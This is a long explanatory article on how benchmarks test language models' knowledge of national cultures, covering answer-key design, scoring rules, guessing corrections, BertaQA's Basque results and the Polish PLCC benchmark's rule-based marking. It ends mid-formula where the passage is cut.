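# Testing whether language models know a national culture: benchmark design and the limits of fixed answer keys

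## What cultural benchmarks measure and what a fixed answer key requires

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, using patterns from a very large body of training text. A cultural benchmark is a fixed set of questions about a people's customs, history, arts or language, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare models, and especially to test whether a model that writes fluent Polish or Portuguese also has the cultural knowledge of people who grew up with the language.

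Most cultural benchmarks mark replies against an answer key, the stored answer or answers that count as correct. How well this works depends on the question. "Who was the first king?", put to someone in Portugal, has one recorded answer, Afonso Henriques, so a program can mark replies instantly. "What do people eat for breakfast?" has many answers, which vary with region, age, income and the day of the week, so someone has to decide what counts as correct before a program can mark replies.

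The question about the king comes from *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidelines for writing a Portuguese benchmark. It shows how a benchmark pairs a task with a metric and uses them to stand in for something nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses that definition in a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. One of its examples is a mathematics test in which the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the final answer matches, and the ability they stand in for is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

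It is hard to say what a cultural benchmark measures. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 39 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture, though some described it very broadly as a group's way of life. Instead, 19 papers used geographical region as a proxy for culture and 19 used language, with 13 using both. A later version of the survey covers more than 90 papers and reports the same lack of definitions.

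Later reviews mostly agree. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, checked 57 papers and found no shared conception of culture; 36% used nationality as a proxy for it, and roughly 37% conceded that their proxy was too limited or too coarse. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, also found inconsistent definitions, and added the anthropological objection that a list of facts misses how people enact culture and argue over it. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, the largest survey, cover more than 375 papers, over half of them from 2025. They decline to define culture and note that many studies still rely on language, region or nationality. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports the same reliance across some 50 papers.

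Some benchmarks do now define culture. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) borrows UNESCO's definition of culture as the collective beliefs, values, customs and practices of a group. But its questions come from a quiz website and cover films, songs and celebrities as well as history and geography, so the definition doesn't seem to have guided their selection much. Readers can learn little about what a benchmark tests from the word "cultural" in its title, so they have to look at the questions.

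### Knowledge, language and values

*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers for using "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" more or less interchangeably. These terms cover at least three different things. A model may know facts about a culture, such as which foods a kosher diet forbids. It may use the culture's language well, getting the grammar right, following idioms and choosing the proper form of address. Or it may share the culture's values, in the limited sense that it answers moral and political questions as members of the culture would.

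Knowledge of a culture and command of its language are separate abilities in practice. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024), in *BERTAQA*, tested knowledge of the Basque Country with the same questions in English and in Basque. A model can also know the facts and still use the language badly. Hindi has three levels of formality for "you", and Adilazuarda and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT chose among them by a crude rule about politeness and slang, ignoring the age and social standing of the people involved. Some benchmarks test both abilities but report them separately. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (Dadas, Grębowiec and colleagues, 2025) has four categories for knowledge of Poland and two, grammar and vocabulary, for Polish itself.

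Tests of values work differently from tests of knowledge. They usually borrow from opinion surveys such as the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits one has no right to, and compare the model's choices with those of the human respondents. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of an etiquette benchmark, makes the same distinction between CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, and GlobalOpinionQA, a comparison with survey opinion. Branco and colleagues reject the survey approach for their purpose because it sorts people by education and class, while much of what a group regards as its culture is shared across both. For example, Portuguese people love fado, the national song tradition, whatever their schooling. The problems of answer keys do not arise in the same form for survey questions, because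 the target is a spread of opinion rather than a single correct answer.

Most work on cultural benchmarks has tested knowledge, for which Chakraborty and colleagues count over 100 datasets. Knowledge also looks like the easiest ability to grade automatically.

### Four conditions for an answer key

Deterministic scoring applies a fixed rule that always gives the same reply the same mark, with no human or model judgement. It is cheap, and anyone can repeat it, but it produces sensible marks only if the question meets four conditions. The guidelines of Branco and colleagues cover most of these conditions, as do the rules for SimpleQA, a general-knowledge benchmark from OpenAI described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024).

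A fixed answer key requires each question to have one correct answer. "What utensils do the Chinese usually use?", an example from CulturalBench, has two, chopsticks and spoons. CulturalBench reports that models often struggle with such questions. A key that lists only "chopsticks" would mark "spoons" wrong. Listing both helps, but the benchmark's designer must then decide whether a reply needs to name one or both. A narrower question often solves the problem. SimpleQA does not allow a question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct, so the question must ask for the city or the company.

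A fixed answer key also requires members of the culture to agree on the answer. BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday customs, includes the question "What do young people from Spain usually drink at the night club?" Each Spaniard may be confident of a single answer, but their answers may differ. The question invites what linguists call a generic, a generalisation that tolerates exceptions, so two people can give different answers without either being plainly wrong. Branco and colleagues argue that such questions also slide towards stereotype. Records can settle a factual dispute, such as when Portugal abolished slavery, but not what young people usually drink. For the abolition date, Branco and colleagues' guidelines give 1869 and reject 1761 because the earlier measure ended only the trafficking.

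The answer also has to stay the same over time. "Who is the current prime minister?" fails, so the guidelines replace it with a question about the prime minister during the COVID-19 pandemic. Branco and colleagues require that a question be answerable from information at least three years old. But they still accept questions whose answers can change, including one about the national football team's top scorer and one about the most recent bridge over the river in the capital. Customs are a harder case because they change without anyone announcing it. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 12% of papers listed this kind of content, fixed at one point in time, among their own limitations.

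Finally, a program must be able to recognise the wording of a correct reply. Consider "What does it mean to carry coals to Newcastle?" English speakers have agreed on the meaning for centuries, so the question passes the other three tests. But one person will say "a pointless errand" and another "taking something to a place that already has plenty of it", and no stored phrase matches every good paraphrase. Even names can vary. Afonso Henriques is also called Afonso I, and a key that lists only one form will reject the other.

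Carefully checked questions can still have faults. SimpleQA includes a question only if a second person independently reached the same answer. Wei and colleagues then gave 1,000 of these questions to a third person. After excluding that person's mistakes and the automatic grader's, they found faults in 2.8% of the questions. The most common were ambiguous questions, reputable sources that contradict each other, and questions with more than one right answer.

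The conditions for a fixed answer key also affect which questions get asked. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates and another quarter are people. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, went through the whole benchmark and found 128 questions about Colombia, of which 117 ask when a municipality was founded. They trace all 117 to a single contributor. A founding date is recorded in an archive and is easy to mark, while the history of the same place before it became a municipality fits the format much less well. From the design alone, they conclude only that oral or contested knowledge fits SimpleQA less easily, not that the benchmark excludes it. The tendency to favour archived facts should matter more in a cultural benchmark, because much of the subject is custom.

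### Question formats and ways of marking

Test designers can loosen these conditions in several ways, each with drawbacks. A multiple-choice question lists the correct answer alongside wrong ones, called distractors. This removes the problem of wording and eases the demand for a single answer, since the correct option only has to be better than the others listed. Mosolova and Seddah compute which option the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. The drawbacks are that the options give hints and that a model can guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right when there are three options.

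In a short-answer question, the model replies in its own words, usually only a few. This is closer to ordinary use, but it brings back the problem that a correct answer can be worded in several ways. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), which presents a public ranking of models for Portuguese, addresses this at the writing stage by including only questions with an unambiguous short answer, typically a name.

Exact match is the strictest way to mark a short answer. It accepts a reply only if it equals a stored answer after normalisation, which removes differences in capitals, punctuation and the like. If the stored answer is "Afonso Henriques", the reply "It was Afonso Henriques" fails. Branco and colleagues use a looser rule that accepts any reply containing the stored answer. This rule accepts the full sentence, but also a hedged reply that names Afonso Henriques and another king.

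Languages with many word endings also need lemmatisation, which reduces each word to its dictionary form. In Polish, "in Kraków" is "w Krakowie", which a plain text comparison would not match to "Kraków" without this step.

A model judge is a second language model that checks whether a reply is correct by comparing it with the stored answer. It handles paraphrase and hedging much better than a search for the stored answer does. For the SimpleQA question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the stored answer is Wout Weghorst. The judge's instructions count "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as wrong, though a search for the stored name would accept it. Dadas and colleagues object that results may depend on which model is the judge. A more basic limit is that the judge still relies on the key, so it can allow for differences in wording but can't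 resolve a question on which people disagree.

Some designers grade long answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grader applies one by one. *CURE* (2025) partly follows this approach. It has models justify their choices in free text and assesses the justifications against cultural criteria.

Most benchmarks still score answers by comparing them with a fixed key. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 17.1% used a model judge.

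### Repeated runs and the margin of error

Deterministic generation is easy to confuse with deterministic scoring. Models normally choose each next word partly at random, so the same question can bring different replies. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. Generation is called deterministic when the temperature is zero, because the model then always takes the most probable continuation and should give the same reply each time. Dadas and colleagues use "deterministic" for both their scoring, which follows written rules, and their generation, for which they set the temperature to zero.

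A fixed marking rule does not imply repeatable replies, or vice versa. If a model's replies vary randomly, its total score changes from run to run even under a fixed rule. A model at temperature zero can still get different marks for the same reply if the judge is inconsistent. *MSQA* (2026) puts every question to a model five times and uses a second model to mark the replies, so both the replies and the marks can vary. A repeatable reply is also not necessarily a confident one. A model that gives one king a probability of 51% and another 49% will name the first every time at temperature zero.

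Repeating the questions shows how much a model's replies vary. It says nothing about the luck involved in which questions the authors happened to write. For that there is a standard formula. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, and the questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% sampling margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is the typical amount by which the draw of questions moves the score, and 1.96 standard errors on either side cover 95% of a normal curve. Dadas and colleagues tested model versions available at the end of 2024, and the best model scored 83% on 600 questions. For that score, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.1411, which gives a standard error of 0.0153 after dividing by 600 and taking the square root. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about plus or minus 3 points, from 80% to 86%. Halving the margin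 takes four times as many questions because *n* is under a square root.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The formula for the margin of error also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that questions were drawn at random and ignores errors in the answer key. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random. When two models are compared, they have usually answered the same questions, so overlapping margins do not show that the models are equal. A better check is to look at the questions that only one of them got right.

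## BertaQA: multiple-choice trivia about the Basque Country, in Basque and English

BertaQA is a trivia test about the Basque Country, a region at the western end of the Pyrenees that lies partly in Spain and partly in France. Each of its 4,756 questions has three options and one stored answer, so a reply can be marked by checking a single letter, without having to judge its wording. One question asks for the birthplace of Julian Retegi, a champion of the Basque ball game pelota, and offers the villages of Areso, Eratsun and Eraso. Some questions, however, have a wrong stored answer or aren't a sensible test of Basque culture.

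Etxaniz and colleagues collected the questions in Basque from public sources that have since disappeared. The sources supplied answers, topics and difficulty labels, and had already divided the questions into local ones, which require knowledge particular to the Basque Country, and global ones, on subjects of wider interest. The researchers inspected this division and found it sound, but no annotator took part in making the Basque version, so the answers counted as correct are mostly those the original quiz writers chose.

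Elhuyar, a professional translation service, then translated the questions into English and flagged any that looked outdated or seemed to have more than one right answer. The researchers reviewed these, corrected a few answers in the key and dropped questions that made sense only to someone who knew Basque, such as those about onomatopoeia.

That left 2,364 local and 2,392 global questions, spread evenly over eight categories such as "Music and Dance" and "Geography and History". The pairing is the best part of the design. A global question about who wrote the James Bond soundtrack has the same source and format as the one about Retegi, so a difference in scores probably reflects the subject. The difference would be harder to interpret if the researchers had borrowed their global questions from another test. Branco and colleagues object, though, that local names in the questions reveal which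 culture the answer belongs to.

Etxaniz and colleagues also checked for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. They searched Google for the exact wording of some questions and got no results. This is fairly weak evidence against contamination, because a page no longer on Google can still be in the web archives that developers use for training. The risk has also grown since 2024, when the researchers put the whole dataset online.

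### Scores from 2024 onwards

In the original tests, five solved examples preceded each question. In English, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, got 72.2% of the local questions and 91.7% of the global ones right. Claude 3 Opus scored almost the same, with 71.9% and 91.9%. The best model with freely downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3 70B, scored 59.6% and 84.7%. Across all the models in this comparison, scores averaged 26.7 percentage points higher on global questions than on local ones.

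BertaQA reports no error bars, on the grounds that its evaluation is deterministic, but the scores still have a sampling margin. For GPT-4 Turbo, it is about 1.8 points either way on local questions and about 1.1 on global ones. The gap between its local and global scores is far too large to be due to chance, but its lead over Claude 3 Opus on local questions is too small to distinguish from chance.

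Local scores also varied a lot by subject. GPT-4 Turbo got 83.0% on Basque society and traditions but only 52.9% on Basque music and dance, where many questions are about which town a dance or band comes from.

Models that did well on global questions generally did well on local ones too (correlation 0.844), so the local half ranks most models much as a general trivia test would. It is more informative for models whose developers have worked specifically on Basque.

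In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B further on Basque text and compared it with newer commercial models. The team is at HiTZ, the research centre at the University of the Basque Country where Etxaniz and colleagues also work. Basque is a low-resource language, meaning that little digital text is available for training. It has about a thousandth as much text as English in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The scores below are for the Basque version of the questions.

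| Model | Local (%) | Global (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024 test) | 71.3 | 90.9 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o (2025 test) | 74.8 | 91.0 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 test) | 80.5 | 93.5 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2025 test) | 53.5 | 83.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with Basque training (2025 test) | 77.7 | 87.4 | 9.7 |

The gap narrowed partly because the global scores had little room to rise. The Basque training raised Llama's local score by 24 points, enough to overtake GPT-4o, which was otherwise the stronger model.

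Researchers still use the test. *La Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of models for the languages of Spain and Latin America, uses it to measure Basque cultural knowledge. In 2026 HiTZ released *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B*, a small model adapted for Basque, Galician and Catalan. It scores 22.1 points higher on the local questions than the model it was built from. The commercial models in the table date from 2024, and far stronger ones have come out since, so a leading model would now probably score at least 80%.

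Sainz and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores match the opinions of Basque speakers. About 1,680 people put their own questions to pairs of models and chose the better reply, casting nearly 13,000 votes. The models' ranking by these votes was close to their ranking by average score on Basque benchmarks, with a rank correlation above 0.8 (1 would mean the same order). BertaQA was among the benchmarks that best matched the votes, and so was its local half, even in English.

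This agreement is encouraging, but much of it comes from the five models at the bottom of the vote. They had not trained on the team's large collection of Basque text, and they also had the lowest local scores, between 43% and 45%. The rankings differ at the top, where voters put GPT-4o ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the adapted Llama, although both beat it on local questions. BertaQA separates models trained on a lot of Basque from models that weren't, but it is much less clear that a Basque user would notice any difference between two good models whose scores are a few points apart.

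### Correcting for guessing

A model that knew nothing about the Basque Country would still score about 33% by picking options at random, which makes raw scores look better than they are. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random. It gets all of the first group right and a third of the second, so its expected accuracy is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/3

and solving for *k* gives

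*k* = (3*p* − 1)/2

Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4 Turbo's local score from 72.2% to about 58%, using (3 × 0.722 − 1)/2, and its global score from 91.7% to about 88%. The gap between the two scores grows from 19.5 points to about 29. The correction multiplies any gap on a three-option test by 1.5, so the average gap of 26.7 points becomes 40.

Someone guessing among three options is wrong, on average, twice for every time they are right. GPT-4 Turbo got about 28% of the local questions wrong, which suggests that it guessed another 14% correctly and did not know the answers to about 42%.

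The correction doesn't change the order of the models, since it treats them all the same way. It matters for estimating how much a model knows, or for comparing tests with different numbers of options. A score of 72% implies 58% knowledge with three options but 63% with four. The correction also shows how little the weakest models knew. It reduces Llama 2 7B's score on local questions in English from 41.5% to 12%.

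The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If a model can rule out one of the three options, it has an even chance of guessing correctly, and the formula overstates what it knows. A distractor that matches a common mistake has the opposite effect, because models then choose the right answer less often than they would by guessing blindly. The options in BertaQA are often similar, such as three villages or three nearby years, so ruling one out is probably harder than on many tests. The corrected figures, including the 58%, are still estimates and not counts of the facts a model knows.

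### What the difficulty labels mean

The questions came labeled "easy", "medium" or "hard", and Etxaniz and colleagues kept those labels. Models score lower on questions labeled harder, as these results for the English version show.

| Model | Local: easy | Local: medium | Local: hard | Global: easy | Global: medium | Global: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.1 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 87.4 |
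| Claude 3 Opus | 79.3 | 69.0 | 66.3 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 89.4 | 82.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.5 | 47.6 | 40.7 | 86.2 | 77.7 | 66.8 |

But all four models did better on hard global questions than on easy local ones, as did every other model in the paper's appendix except the three that HiTZ had trained further on Basque. The difficulty labels presumably reflect what a Basque quiz audience would find easy, such as the location of a nearby district. A model's accuracy seems to depend more on how much was written about a subject than on how easy a quiz writer thought the question was.

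A question can also seem hard because something is wrong with it. Etxaniz and colleagues took 50 local questions that their best models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had answered incorrectly, and searched the web for the answers. They report finding the answer fairly easily for 24 questions, with more effort for 20, and not at all for 16, which adds up to 60 rather than 50. The labels on the individual questions in their tables do total 50 (15 easy to find, 19 difficult and 16 not found), so at least the count of 16 looks right.

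Many of the 34 questions they could answer are obscure. One asks which amphibian lives on Mount Urgull, a hill in San Sebastián, and another the home town of the band Pi LT. These are fair questions for a local quiz. Ten of the 50 are labelled "easy", including one that asks which province contains the Gorbeialdea district.

The 16 questions whose answers the researchers could not confirm by searching are more of a problem. For half of them, searching led to a wrong answer. One of the 16 asks when the science programme *Teknopolis* is on television, and the stored answer, "On Saturdays at 15:00", holds only until the broadcaster changes its schedule. Another asks who "currently" directs a group in the town of Ibarra. Some ask for the exception, such as which subject was *not* addressed at the Basque Floral Games, and it is hard to find a page that states what didn't happen. The researchers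 also could not confirm that Pamplona's general hospital dates from 1545 rather than 1554 or 1555, the other options, or the stored answer to "How many echidna species are there?", which is in the local set although echidnas are Australasian mammals.

This puts a rough limit on what the local score can show. GPT-4 Turbo missed about 658 local questions. If 16 in 50 of those were also impossible to check, about 210 questions, or 9% of the local set, would be in doubt. The true figure may well be lower, since a question that two strong models miss is more likely to be faulty than one that a single model misses. A stored answer can also be right even if it isn't on the web, since someone in Ibarra knows who directs the group. Etxaniz and colleagues did not test any people, so there is no score from a well-informed Basque to show how high a model could reasonably score.

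TriviaRoomQA, a newer trivia test published by Mosolova and Seddah in July 2026, does include a small human comparison. It has 3,300 four-option questions in six European languages and 5,340 more in French only. Its difficulty labels ("beginner", "confirmed" and "expert") are also inherited, from its source quiz website. On the French questions, the average accuracy of 30 open models was 60% at the beginner level, 52% at confirmed and 48% at expert.

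Mosolova and Seddah then gave five French speakers the questions from the six topics on which the models did best and the six on which they did worst. On the topics that models found hard, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near 25%, the score expected from guessing, at every level. They conclude that difficulty means something different for models and for people, which is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. They chose those topics because the models had done badly on them, so the models' scores had almost no room to fall as the questions got harder.

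All 30 models chose the correct diameter for the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a market trader, even though millions of teenagers could.

TriviaRoomQA also shows why it helps that BertaQA's two halves share a source and cover the same categories. Even European models scored lower on questions about Europe than on those about any other continent. Mosolova and Seddah attribute this to the choice of questions, since the European ones include French cheeses and forgotten comedians while the African ones include ancient Egypt. A low score for a region may just mean that the questions about it were harder.

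### Asking in Basque and asking in English

BertaQA has the same questions in both languages, so it can test whether a model's knowledge depends on the language of the question. Most of the 2024 models did worse in Basque. Claude 3 Opus scored about the same in both languages, but Llama 2 70B dropped from 49.2% in English to 37.4% in Basque on local questions, and from 77.7% to 54.2% on global ones. GPT-4.1 also did worse in Basque on a different test, *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), where it answered 53.6% of questions about everyday life in the Basque Country correctly in English and 46.0% in Basque.

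These drops can make the gap between local and global scores misleading. In Basque, Llama 2 7B had the smallest gap of the original models, at 2.2 points, but it had no special knowledge of Basque culture. It scored 34.9% on local questions and 37.1% on global ones, both close to chance.

Etxaniz and colleagues then tested Latxa, a family of models that HiTZ had made by continuing to train Llama 2 on Basque text, mostly news and other web pages. The 70B version scored 62.6% on local questions in English, 13.5 points more than the original Llama 2. With the correction for guessing, the score rises from 24% to 44%. Latxa had learned about the Basque Country in Basque and could use that knowledge in English, which the researchers call the first solid evidence of knowledge passing from a low-resource language to a high-resource one.

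The same training lowered the model's score on global questions by 4.1 points, and that of the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, by 11.1. A researcher who tested only global questions would have concluded that Basque training makes a model worse in English, and Etxaniz and colleagues suggest that earlier studies made this mistake.

The loss doesn't seem inevitable, though. When Sainz and colleagues repeated the exercise with the newer Llama 3.1 70B, its English score rose by 17.7 points on local questions and 3.0 on global ones. They had mixed English instructions into the training, which might have protected the model's older knowledge. But a smaller Llama 3.1, trained further without any instructions, also kept its global score (75.6% before, 76.1% after), and its local score rose by 12.6 points. The damage in 2024 probably had more to do with the older Llama 2 models than with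 Basque.

Latxa did better still on local questions when the researchers asked them in Basque. The 70B version scored 64.9% in Basque and 62.6% in English, but it did slightly better in English on global questions. The differences are small, but the two smaller versions show the same pattern. Etxaniz and colleagues conclude that models don't store knowledge fully independently of language, and that they answer best in the language in which they learned the fact.

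A common workaround for models that are weak in Basque is to have a separate program translate the question into English before the model answers it. This raised Llama 2 70B's score by 16.8 points on global questions but only 5.3 on local ones. It lowered Latxa 70B's score, and did so much more on local questions, where the score fell by 18.6 points. A likely reason is that translation software gets the names of villages, dances and magazines wrong, and these names are often the whole content of a local question.

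### Separating weak language from missing knowledge

A model can score badly in a local language because it doesn't understand the question well or because it doesn't know the answer, and a raw score doesn't show which. Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, asked models about the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries in seven languages. The models usually did best in English, and often scored higher on questions about a country in English than in that country's main language. The questions may have contributed to this, because the researchers took their lists of facts from English Wikipedia and translated them with software. But even with better questions, a higher score in English could mean only that the models read English better.

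Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, try to separate the two causes. They tested 79 models in 13 local languages, including Chinese, French, Nepali and Telugu but not Basque. Each language had two sets of four-option questions. The culture-specific set comes mostly from regional exams and benchmarks, and native speakers chose the questions that need local knowledge. The culture-agnostic set has general questions that should be equally answerable anywhere. The models answered both sets in the local language and in English.

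The two sets differ in difficulty, so the researchers did not compare raw percentages. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty *b* and each test-taker an ability *θ*. The probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance, and a higher ability raises the odds. Each language model gets four abilities, one for each combination of question set and language. From these, Zhang and colleagues calculate three gaps:

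- **Global gap:** ability in the local language minus ability in English, on culture-agnostic questions. This measures how much worse the model handles the language.
- **Local gap:** the same difference on culture-specific questions. This mixes command of the language with access to local knowledge.
- **Knowledge gap:** the local gap minus the global gap. This should leave only the part that concerns local knowledge.

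In Zhang and colleagues' main results, the global gap was negative for every model and language, with an average of −0.79. At that average, a model that got 70% right in English would get about 51% right in the local language on questions of the same difficulty. The global gap was widest for the languages with the least text. The local gap favoured the local language for Chinese and French, but favoured English for many of the others. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local knowledge is usually easier to reach through the local language, and that models' weak command of the language hides this advantage.

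Five models that developers had each adapted to a single language were also tested, and all of them did better in that language than in English on culture-specific questions. But compared with general models, the knowledge gap was larger for the three adapted to Greek or Polish and slightly smaller for the two adapted to Persian and Arabic. So adaptation doesn't always add local knowledge, and sometimes it may only help a model use the knowledge it already has.

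The method may overstate the advantage because the Rasch model makes no allowance for guessing. BertaQA's figures show how much this can matter. When the questions switch from English to Basque, Llama 2 70B's score falls by about 1.08 on global questions and 0.48 on local ones, measured in log-odds, the scale that the Rasch model uses. A rough version of the method would therefore give Basque a knowledge advantage of 0.60. But the local score fell less because it was already closer to the 33% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, the falls are about 1.47 and 1.57, and the advantage disappears. Zhang and colleagues excluded models that scored below 35% on any set, but with four options that cutoff is only 10 points above chance.

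The other reason is the direction of translation. The culture-agnostic questions were translated from English into the local languages, and the culture-specific ones from the local language into English. A translated question is often a little clumsier than the original. That would favour English on the culture-agnostic questions and the local language on the culture-specific ones, which is the pattern the method counts as local knowledge. Native speakers checked the English translations and removed the poor ones, so the effect may be small, but it can't be ruled out.

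Neither problem fully explains the result. Guessing can't make a model score higher in the local language than in English, and the four commercial models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly did so on culture-specific questions. BertaQA also avoids the translation problem, because both of its halves were originally written in Basque. Latxa still did better in Basque on the local half and better in English on the global half. On the log-odds scale, its knowledge advantage in Basque is between 0.17 and 0.24 across its three sizes, compared with an average of 0.83 for the five adapted models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Latxa is an older model and Basque is only one language, but the comparison suggests that the advantage is real and much smaller than *The Masked Advantage* makes it look.

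## The Polish competency benchmark: scoring free text with written rules

A program marking a BertaQA reply only has to check which of three options the model chose. In the Polish linguistic and cultural competency benchmark (PLCC), the model writes its answer in Polish, and a program checks the text against rules specific to that question. Dadas and colleagues at the National Information Processing Institute in Warsaw point out that checking answers this way costs less than using a model judge. Running their whole test on GPT-4o cost less than a dollar.

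The team prepared 600 questions by hand, 100 in each of six categories. Four categories cover knowledge of Poland. History starts with Mieszko I, the country's first recorded ruler, and geography includes wildlife, mines and borders as well as mountains and cities. Culture and tradition includes Slavic mythology, cooking and clothes, while art and entertainment ranges from painting to television stars. The other two test the Polish language. Grammar includes spelling, parts of speech, phonetics and rhetorical figures, and vocabulary focuses on rarer words, idioms, dialect and slang.

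About half the questions are closed, meaning the model picks one or more options, matches two sets of items, or filters a list. The rest usually need a sentence containing one or more particular facts, and most questions come with an instruction to answer briefly and without comment. A single correction for guessing, like the one for BertaQA, wouldn't work here because the odds vary by format. A guess has a one-in-four chance of being right on a question with four options, but only one in 24 when matching four items to four others. Guessing probably doesn't add much overall, since the weakest model in the original tests scored only 17.7%.

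The benchmark mixes questions that most Poles could answer with questions about the culture of a single region or an ethnic minority. Dadas and colleagues don't label individual questions by difficulty or report scores for Polish people, so a score of 60% could mean that a model knows what most Poles know but misses regional details, or that it has odd gaps everywhere.

### How the scorer reads a reply

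Suppose the test included this invented question: "Jakie dwa rodzaje smażonych ciastek tradycyjnie je się w tłusty czwartek?" ("What two kinds of fried pastry do people traditionally eat on Fat Thursday?"). Fat Thursday is the last Thursday before Lent. The answer is *pączki* (doughnuts) and *faworki* (crisp ribbons of dough), which people in some regions call *chrust*.

The program would mark a reply in four steps:

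1. It sends the question to the model as a single message, with no standing instructions and with the temperature at zero. Suppose the model replies, "Polacy objadają się wtedy pączkami i faworkami" ("Poles stuff themselves with doughnuts and faworki then").
2. It normalises the reply by removing punctuation and other symbols and putting every letter in lower case.
3. It lemmatises the text, so that *pączkami* and *faworkami* become the dictionary forms *pączek* and *faworek*.
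4. It checks the conditions that the question's author wrote. The model gets one point if the reply meets all of them and zero otherwise.

This question needs only an **include** condition, which lists what the reply must contain:

(*pączek*) AND (*faworek* OR *chrust*)

Each pair of brackets holds one required item, and the words inside are alternatives, a structure logicians call conjunctive normal form. The model's reply matches both brackets, so it passes, as would "pączki i chrust". A reply that mentions only doughnuts scores zero.

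The author can also set a minimum number of matches. For a question that asks for any three Polish winners of the Nobel Prize in Literature, the scoring rule could list all of them and require three. Setting a maximum as well helps against models that name more options than the question asked for.

An **exclude** condition fails any reply that contains a forbidden word, such as one of the wrong options in a closed question.

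An **order** condition requires expressions to appear in a certain sequence, which suits questions that ask for sorting or matching. If a question lists the Battle of Grunwald (1410), the baptism of Poland (966) and the relief of Vienna (1683) and asks for them in date order, the condition requires the baptism first, then Grunwald, then Vienna. Only the first appearance of each expression counts, so a model that copied out the question's list before giving the correct order would fail.

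Finally, a **regex** condition searches the original reply for a regular expression, a pattern such as "any word beginning with *prze*". It can count the matches, require them all to be the same length, and look each one up in a Polish dictionary. A question can therefore ask for four words beginning with *prze* without anyone having to list the many acceptable answers. Deterministic scoring can handle some very open questions this way, provided a pattern covers every correct answer.

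All-or-nothing marking makes questions with several parts hard. If a model has a 90% chance of knowing each of five facts, and the chances are independent, it gets all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) later extended the rules to questions about images and audio, and added a "soft" score for partial credit. For an include condition, the soft score is the share of required items in the reply, so a reply with only the doughnuts would get 0.5. The strict score is still the main one.

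### Correct replies that fail and wrong replies that pass

Many Poles would answer the Fat Thursday question with "pączki i chruściki". This is correct, since *chruściki* is another common name for the ribbons, but it fails. Lemmatisation turns *chruściki* into *chruścik*, which is a different dictionary word from *chrust*, and the condition doesn't list it. A question writer who thinks of the word can easily add it, but a test that covers dialects and regional customs will have many such words.

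The opposite error, passing a wrong answer, is harder to prevent. "Pączki i pierniki, ale nie faworki" ("Doughnuts and gingerbread, but not faworki") is wrong but passes because it contains both required words. An exclude condition for gingerbread would catch this reply, but not the same reply with cheesecake in place of gingerbread. Excluding the word *nie* ("not") would catch both, but it would also fail the correct answer "Nie tylko pączki, ale i faworki" ("Not only doughnuts but faworki too").

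A simple formula gives the effect of these errors on a score. Let *p* be the share of a model's replies that are really correct, *r* the share of correct replies that the scorer rejects, and *a* the share of wrong replies that it accepts. The reported score is then

*s* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

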